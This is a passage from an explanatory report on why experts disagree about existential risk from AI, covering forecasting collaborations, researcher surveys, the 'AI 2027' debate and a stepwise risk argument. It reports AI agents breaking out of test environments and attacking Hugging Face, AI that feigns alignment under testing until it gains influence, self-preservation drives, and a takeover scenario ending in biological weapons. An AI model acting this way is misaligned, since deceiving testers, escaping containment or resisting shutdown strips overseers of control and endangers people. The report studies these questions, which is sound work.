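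A second score measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer. The best crux on this measure was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities) or a similar organisation would conclude that leading models can copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

The calculation for a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, shows why even this crux achieves little:

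| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree more, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake only barely more. If evaluators don't find them, Yael will become a little less worried. The method combines their two forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. This gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 5.35%, or 1.2 points, because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

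Part of the reason is arithmetical. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later raise it above 1%, because the average of their possible later estimates would then exceed 0.1%. If two people agreed that some likely event in the next few years would settle the matter, they would already disagree less. The 5% figure is also for one question at a time. FRI didn't ask how people would react if several surprising things happened together, which might change their estimates much more.

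The break-ins by AI agents in July 2026 would not by themselves count as a "yes" on this crux, because an evaluator has to conclude that models have all three abilities. But they should have raised most people's estimates of the probability of a "yes".

The two groups' other cruxes had little in common. The concerned group's were about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. If they did, the group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. One of the five is Paul Christiano, whose warning in September 2026 gives little sign that he will halve his estimate.

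Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Most participants would not change their estimates if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030. They disagreed widely about whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070, with a median probability of 43% among the concerned and 2% among the sceptics. Ten of the 22 thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought it would be evidence that people can control powerful AI, while others thought it would be evidence that powerful AI had arrived.

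### A thousand years of possible harm

The groups' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider set of harms. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI causing average well-being to fall below 4 out of 10. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability that at least one of these would happen.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
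|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than their overall figure, which can happen because each is a separate median.

Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

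This is good evidence that many sceptics don't consider AI harmless, but weaker evidence of agreement, because a person who mainly expects misery in 2600 and one who expects extinction in 2050 can give similar totals. The sceptic also has more reason to wait, since people would have centuries to prepare. Some sceptics still wanted action now, and one said even a 1% chance of most of humanity dying was far too high.

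Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement about the risk this century mainly to four things: how soon AI far surpasses people, whether it develops dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society responds.

### Which claim is extraordinary?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was the claim that people would survive for long alongside something more intelligent.

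One concerned participant noticed that both sides were multiplying probabilities. Sceptics listed everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and got a small chance of extinction, while concerned participants listed everything that must go right for humanity to survive and got a small chance of survival. Either method can mislead if the person using it treats steps as independent when one makes the next more likely.

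The groups also differed in how far they trusted theory. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be an alignment solution that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work in principle. If that happened, the concerned group's median would drop to 2%, but the sceptics' would not change.

The project didn't test this fourth explanation as it tested the others. Nobody measured how much the participants trust theoretical arguments on subjects other than AI, so it isn't clear whether they have different worldviews or only different views about AI.

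### Who took part and what they were asked

Twenty-two people are too few to rank most of the cruxes reliably, and they were not a random sample. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. FRI also asked the sceptics to read a series by Holden Karnofsky, the funder's co-founder. If anything, these choices should have helped the concerned side persuade the sceptics, so they don't explain why it failed. But the 25% came from people whom a particular network considered good advocates.

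Only two of the sceptics were subject experts rather than superforecasters. The project is therefore better evidence of why forecasters disagree with AI safety researchers than of why LeCun disagrees with Hinton.

Some of the definitions were awkward. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count, though it is much of what Christiano and others fear. One concerned participant lowered their estimate for this reason, because they had come to think takeover was more likely relative to catastrophe. The question about an AI avoiding being switched off was also vague. A model that rents servers and copies itself to them might qualify, or the question might require a model that can break into a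 guarded data centre, which is far harder.

People's guesses about how they would react to future events were also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two increasingly deadly AI disasters would raise their estimate to 37%. When FRI asked for about an hour's thought on a similar question, the answer was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. One person said 90% and another said 6%.

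It is hard to say whether so little movement is unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Most of those projects could run an experiment, which is not possible for questions about the year 2100.

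### Checking the 2022 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Averaged across that result and the results on three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given what happened a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%.

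Since most of the 2023 sceptics were superforecasters from this tournament, their expectation that AI will develop slowly deserves less trust than it did. But four results about AI's abilities are weak evidence of what a very capable system would do with those abilities, so they don't establish that the experts are right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

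Many more answers will be known in 2030. They will show which group understood the decade better, though it is unclear how much that should influence a forecast for 2100.

### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read works published in April 2025 seemed to have almost nothing in common. "AI 2027" is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates towards superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity, which changed the world over decades. Narayanan had co-written one of the first replies to the 2023 extinction statement.

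That July, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop to look for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. They instead wrote up 11 points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Asterisk magazine published in November 2025.

The essay defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Their main dispute is over when or whether it will arrive. The three "AI 2027" authors who signed the essay gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform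 the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

The teams also agreed that AI would probably soon match experts on most existing benchmarks, and that in 2029 it might still fail to book a flight. The first forecast has held up well on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test they named. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard one. Both teams had expected such scores, so the result doesn't show which of them is right.

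Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with "AI 2027" about what slows AI down. "AI 2027" predicts that once AI can do AI research, it will overcome most other obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles lie outside the software, such as the time an industry needs to test and adopt a new tool. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They have thus identified an event that should change their minds, which makes the concession valuable.

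The two teams agree more substantially on policy. They say alignment remains unsolved and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want independent audits, whistleblower protection and no autonomous AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also think very rapid, secret progress inside a company would be dangerous. A government could act on all of this without first deciding which team is right about 2035. But the essay gives no probability of extinction and doesn't settle whether such measures would be enough.

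Other exchanges between the camps were less successful. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that society can control AI without solving alignment. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Alexander mostly talked past them. He treated self-improving AI as central to the disagreement, but they had barely mentioned it because they thought outside obstacles would still apply. They preferred moderated conversations, in which each side can ask basic questions before anything is published.

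In the same guide, they wrote that controlling AI without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard". OpenAI's failure in July 2026 to notice that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face is evidence against this, though they could reply that better containment would have been fairly easy.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

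Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. It has some advantages for a regulator because it is a single number, takes little computation, and doesn't stop at 100% as an exam score does.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

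That last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can make the model better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its agents through reinforcement learning. Christiano fears that such training teaches agents to seek power and hide what they have done, so a badly chosen limit might encourage the behaviour that worries him most.

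Kaplan's data are also evidence against a simple alternative, limiting the computing power used in training. He wrote that most of the recent growth in capability came from better algorithms, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

This exchange was shorter and more constructive than the quarrels over open models and regulatory capture. One company made a specific proposal, and its main rival answered with evidence. They also faced an easier question than FRI had, since both already accepted that some limit might be needed. But they had no neutral judge, and each could gain from a measure that constrained its rival more than itself.

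As in an adversarial collaboration, the two companies could agree in advance on what would show that perplexity is a bad measure. An independent evaluator could take pairs of models with the same perplexity but different amounts of reinforcement learning, and test them on long, difficult tasks. If the models in each pair performed about equally well, Kaplan's objection would be much weaker. If the models with more reinforcement learning did far better, OpenAI would need a different measure.

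## What surveys of AI researchers find

In 2023 both LeCun and Ng said that a quiet majority of AI scientists were not alarmed. That October, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed thousands of AI researchers. Half of those who answered its main question on extinction risk gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. But when a team at University College London (UCL) asked a larger group what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk.

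*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the first result, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported the second. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a much smaller group to find out what worried and unworried experts believe.

| Survey | Question | People | Response rate | Result |
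|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | How likely is extinction or similar disempowerment? | 2,778 | 15% | Median of 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | What one thing worries you most? | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 4% to 8%, depending on who counts | 3% named existential risk |
| Field | Do you agree with nine statements, and do you know eight concepts? | 111 | about 10% | Two sets of linked beliefs |

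### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. It offered them $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. In the plainest version, respondents estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

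By this measure neither Hinton nor LeCun is typical of the field, since LeCun's estimate of almost zero is below the median and Hinton's 10% to 20% is above it. But Hinton's estimate is not an outlier. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The second version asked only about disasters caused by humans' inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. That figure can't be right if the first version's 5% is, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change of wording doubled the median. The third version asked about the next 100 years, and its median was again 5%. Wording mattered even more for dates. The researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines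 would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation.

The 5% also includes disasters other than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that some respondents wrote about other disasters, and that literal extinction may account for a small part of their figure. News headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity left this out.

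### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion, and he doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

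Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. She thought at least one survey should measure whether AI researchers take existential risk seriously. In the FAQ she adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before seeing any mention of extinction.

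Dietterich's complaint about assumptions is fair for the questions that contain them, but the plain extinction question does not, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible can answer zero. His doubt that the answers reflect careful analysis does apply to the 5% figure, and Grace largely shares it. She calls the forecasts rough estimates and defends them mainly as evidence against the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. The forecasts can show that researchers are worried even if the researchers aren't good forecasters.

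It is less clear how firmly AI researchers hold the 5% estimate. In one experiment that Grace discusses, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave the odds of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given in the usual format. Grace replies that someone who thinks the chance is tiny would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that she knows of no other study with this result. Nobody seems to have tried the format on AI researchers, though it would take little effort.

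### Who answers

Different groups give very different answers to nearly the same question. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version before the speakers began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are not a random sample. The respondents to the AI Impacts survey may not have been one either, because 85% of the people it contacted did not take part.

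Grace has a good reply to the suspicion that safety enthusiasts produced the result. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This doesn't account for sceptics who, like Dietterich, refuse on principle to take part. A very small informal poll suggested that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, though Grace thinks this unlikely and expects little effect on the results either way. But 10% would be about 1,700 people, compared with the 2,778 who answered. If all of them would have said zero, including them would move the median to near the 20th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which could be well below 5%.

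Other biases may run the opposite way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. Separately, Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, complained that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 answers as its benchmark for the answers 241 language models gave to the same question. The models' answers probably reflect training data that includes published expert polls.

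In a newer survey of AI researchers, more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Researchers might want that because of cyberattacks or lost jobs, so the result doesn't update the 5% figure. In the UCL survey two years earlier, four in ten said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible (Tech Brew, 2025). The two questions differ too much for the results to show a trend.

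### Asking for the main worry

The UCL team thought AI Impacts was wrong to ask researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. So in June and July 2024 the team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words.

The survey team emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and paid no one to take part. The 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey, but the analysis includes only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those emailed. By comparison, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted started its survey and 14% finished it.

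The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk was at 3.4%, below bias and privacy and slightly above overuse.

The ranking depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk. Together, these five categories account for at most 12% of answers, or less if some answers fell into more than one. As a single category, they would rank above malicious use. But one could also combine malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which appeared in nearly 25% of answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges that the 3% for existential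 risk "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment (Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

However the answers are grouped, most researchers did not name anything close to extinction. Only 5% of those who thought AGI was inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. The second group worried more about hype (10%, compared with 2%). They all answered in the summer of 2024, two years before AI agents broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, so some might answer differently now.

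### How both results can be true

Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions. Forty put the chance of extinction at 1%, 57 put it at 5%, and three put it at 60%, so the median is 5%. If the three who said 60% name extinction as their main worry, and the other 97 name fraud, fake news or unemployment, then 3% name existential risk. Either an alarming or a reassuring headline about these answers could be accurate.

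Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance might think it is a century away, or that she can do nothing about it, while she sees fake videos every week. The AI Impacts respondents seem to have had a similar mix of worries. More than half thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality.

Giving extinction a 5% chance and worrying more about fake news is still odd. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. A researcher who took her number literally, and expected the danger within her children's lifetimes, would probably put extinction first among her worries. Perhaps many respondents wrote 5% to mean "I can't rule it out", which is close to what Lohn calls ignorance. The two surveys can't settle this, because their samples differed and neither had respondents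 explain their number.

People also read too much into each result. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence, but 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24% disagreed. A researcher can expect AGI and still worry most about criminals using AI. Campaigners err in the other direction when they cite the 5% figure as proof that AI researchers are frightened, since 87% of respondents in the UCL survey thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

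### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

Most of Field's respondents had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the share of all respondents who agreed with each statement, then the average rating in each group.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
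|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
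| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups differ little on whether machines will develop a drive to preserve themselves, a question LeCun and Bengio have argued about for years. The groups disagree much more about whether people could simply switch the machines off.

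Field found that people who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch would work. Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. The other view, "AI as uncontrollable agent", is that AI will have self-preservation drives and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

Field's analysis linked two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25. It did not sort people into camps, although Field writes that experts "cluster into two viewpoints". At a correlation of 0.25, one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must hold a mixture of the two views. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that these risks are overstated, at least a fifth agreed with both.

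The safety researchers' column needs particular caution because it probably reflects only seven people's ratings. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the 111 respondents, or about ten people, but ten whole-number ratings can't average 1.86, while all nine of the group's averages are possible with seven. In a group of seven, one person answering 5 instead of 1 would have moved the average by more than half a point. Most of these respondents also came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so they may not be typical of safety researchers.

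### Unfamiliarity or disagreement

Field also asked how well people knew certain concepts. The abstract states that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this contradicts the paper's table, where 21% is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. In the same table, 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it. Still, the table shows that many machine-learning experts have not studied a central argument for extinction risk.

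A person can have the idea without knowing the term. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, more than knew the name for the argument. Large minorities were also unfamiliar with standard terms from their own field, such as empirical risk minimization (43%), the principle of training a model to make as few errors as possible on the data it has.

Respondents who were less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be less concerned about the risks. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. There was a weak negative correlation (−0.23) between knowing instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting it.

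A sceptic would reverse the explanation and say that researchers who already fear AI are more likely to read about instrumental convergence, just as believers in astrology are probably more likely to learn what a rising sign is. The safety researchers presumably know these terms because of their job, and in a sample this small they could account for much of the correlation. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their fear to ignorance with about as much justification.

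One part of the study could have supported Field's explanation. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants' opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. But the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

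The other evidence also suggests that familiarity makes fairly little difference. In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those from people who had hardly thought about them. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, mostly forecasters rather than AI researchers, knew the case for concern well and remained unconvinced.

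## Why the experts reach different answers

Experts who know the case for extinction risk well still disagree about it, so they probably disagree about particular parts of it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case into six premises and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 10%. A shorter version has four steps:

1. AI far beyond human ability arrives within the period in question.
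2. Some of these systems come to have goals that endanger people.
3. They are able to kill everyone.
4. Society fails to stop them.

Each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. The list covers only AI systems that act against people's wishes. It excludes murderers who use an obedient AI and takeovers that leave people alive.

### How moderate differences multiply

The table uses invented numbers to show how two people who differ moderately at each step can reach final estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

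| Step | Worried expert | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI far beyond human ability arrives | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |
| Its goals endanger people | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| It is able to kill everyone | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Society fails to stop it | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| All four | 20% | 0.12% | 168 |

Each total in the bottom row is the product of the four estimates above it. The totals match the final medians of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, but the estimates for the steps did not come from those groups.

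Neither person could close the gap by winning one argument. If the sceptic accepted the worried expert's 60% estimate for society's failure, the sceptic's total would rise only to 0.72%. If the worried expert instead accepted the sceptic's estimate, the worried expert's total would fall to about 3.4%, still 28 times the sceptic's original total.

### Will AI far beyond human ability arrive?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that AI won't stop at the human level. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Computers also have physical advantages. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a company can often make an AI system bigger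 by plugging in more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

Go is a favourable example because its fixed rules and clear winner let a program practise against itself millions of times, which isn't possible with running a hospital. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ng, who all expect people to stay ahead of AI for decades, are among the clearest opponents of this step.

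The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a passage in which he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines. He argues that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

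Scott Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect improvement to stop just below the human level. He adds that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts. This is a good reply to the claim that general intelligence is a meaningless idea, but it doesn't answer the point about experiments, which matters more for whether an AI system could kill everyone.

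Other experts accept that AI will reach that point but disagree about how fast. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of "AI 2027", discuss whether the self-improvement loop that Christiano fears could run on a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance that the loop will bring enormous progress within three years, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he would probably side with the worried expert if "the period in question" ran to 2100.

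### Would its goals endanger people?

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. To finish a year-long project, a system has to keep track of the goal, notice setbacks and find ways around them, whether or not it "wants" anything in a human sense. Companies are trying to build such systems because they are useful.

The goal may then be wrong. Developers often train models on human feedback, rewarding the answers people prefer. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, points out that if slaveholders had trained an AI this way, it would have learned to argue for slavery. He thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that today's models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do much damage when they misbehave.

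Testing might not reveal the problem. Carlsmith argues that a capable system with long-term aims would understand what its testers want to see and behave well until it had more influence. To do this, the system must know something about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a separate condition that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are still in training.

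LeCun rejects this step because he thinks machines will have only the drives that people build into them, and Melanie Mitchell has argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant. Arepo (2026), who isn't an expert but has recently spent 200 to 300 hours on technical safety work, argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that the theory behind this step is defined so vaguely that it may not predict anything. That is a fair complaint about a supposed law covering all intelligent agents, but the extinction argument doesn't require such a law, because it would be enough for some very capable systems to seek power.

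Some people who are worried about AI also think MIRI sets the standard for safety too high. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI system with very alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, developers don't have to reproduce human values exactly, which would be much harder. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but wrote the essay before joining, according to *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025).

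### Could it kill everyone?

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compares a fight against superintelligence to a game of chess against Magnus Carlsen. He is sure Carlsen would win, but less sure which piece would deliver checkmate, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. The analogy is an answer to critics who reject the whole argument because they find one account of how AI would win far-fetched, since a person can be right that a much stronger opponent will win without being able to predict how.

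But chess suits the argument unusually well, because both players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. Carlsen would very probably lose to a decent club player if he started without his queen and both rooks. An escaped AI system might start with some stolen computing power and no factories, laboratories or hands. Superior intelligence would help it get those things, but somebody might notice first.

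In "AI 2027", the AI has time to build up its forces. In the darker ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent system first appears aligned and brings cures for most diseases. It covers land with factories and solar panels, then releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. By then its economy can run without people. This makes the scenario more plausible as an account of how AI might kill everyone, but it also depends more on people having handed over control.

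Marcus rejects this step most directly. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", starting with a machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. His argument about experiments is stronger. Nobody has ever tested a weapon that kills eight billion people, and an AI system that designed one would have to get it right without a full trial. The usual answer is that the system could combine several weapons and hunt down survivors, but that again requires resources.

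### Would people stop it?

An obviously dangerous AI system would be hard to sell, so the worrying case is a system that passes its tests and is very useful. Carlsmith compares such a system to a laboratory of chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be far cleverer than people. The chimpanzees would design vaccines and win elections for whoever gave them food and entertainment, but they would seize power if they saw a good chance. If a pandemic started or a rival began using them, many people would find it hard to leave them in their cages.

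Competition would make this worse. A company might take a risk that is worthwhile for itself but terrible for the world, and as more companies and governments acquired such systems, the chance that at least one would act recklessly would grow. But Carlsmith points out that drug companies also compete to be first, and regulation, legal liability and market pressure have kept them from a race to the bottom on safety. The people who release a dangerous AI system could also die from it, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than someone who burns coal has.

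LeCun, who expects engineers to correct AI's faults as they go, is also the best-known opponent of this step. Other optimists expect a frightening accident to force governments to act. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a philosophy blogger gave a 60% chance that people would catch misaligned AI systems doing something alarming and shut them down in time.

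### When splitting an argument misleads

The same reviewer split the argument into five stages and arrived at a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI:

| Stage | Chance that it goes badly |
|---|---|
| People build AI that could decide to seize power | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% |
| People don't catch it and shut it down | 40% |
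| It is able to defeat humanity | 80% |
| All five | 2.6% |

Harms objected that this is an example of what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Yudkowsky illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had cleared four, the same method implied a 25% chance of clearing the last two, while prediction markets implied 74%.

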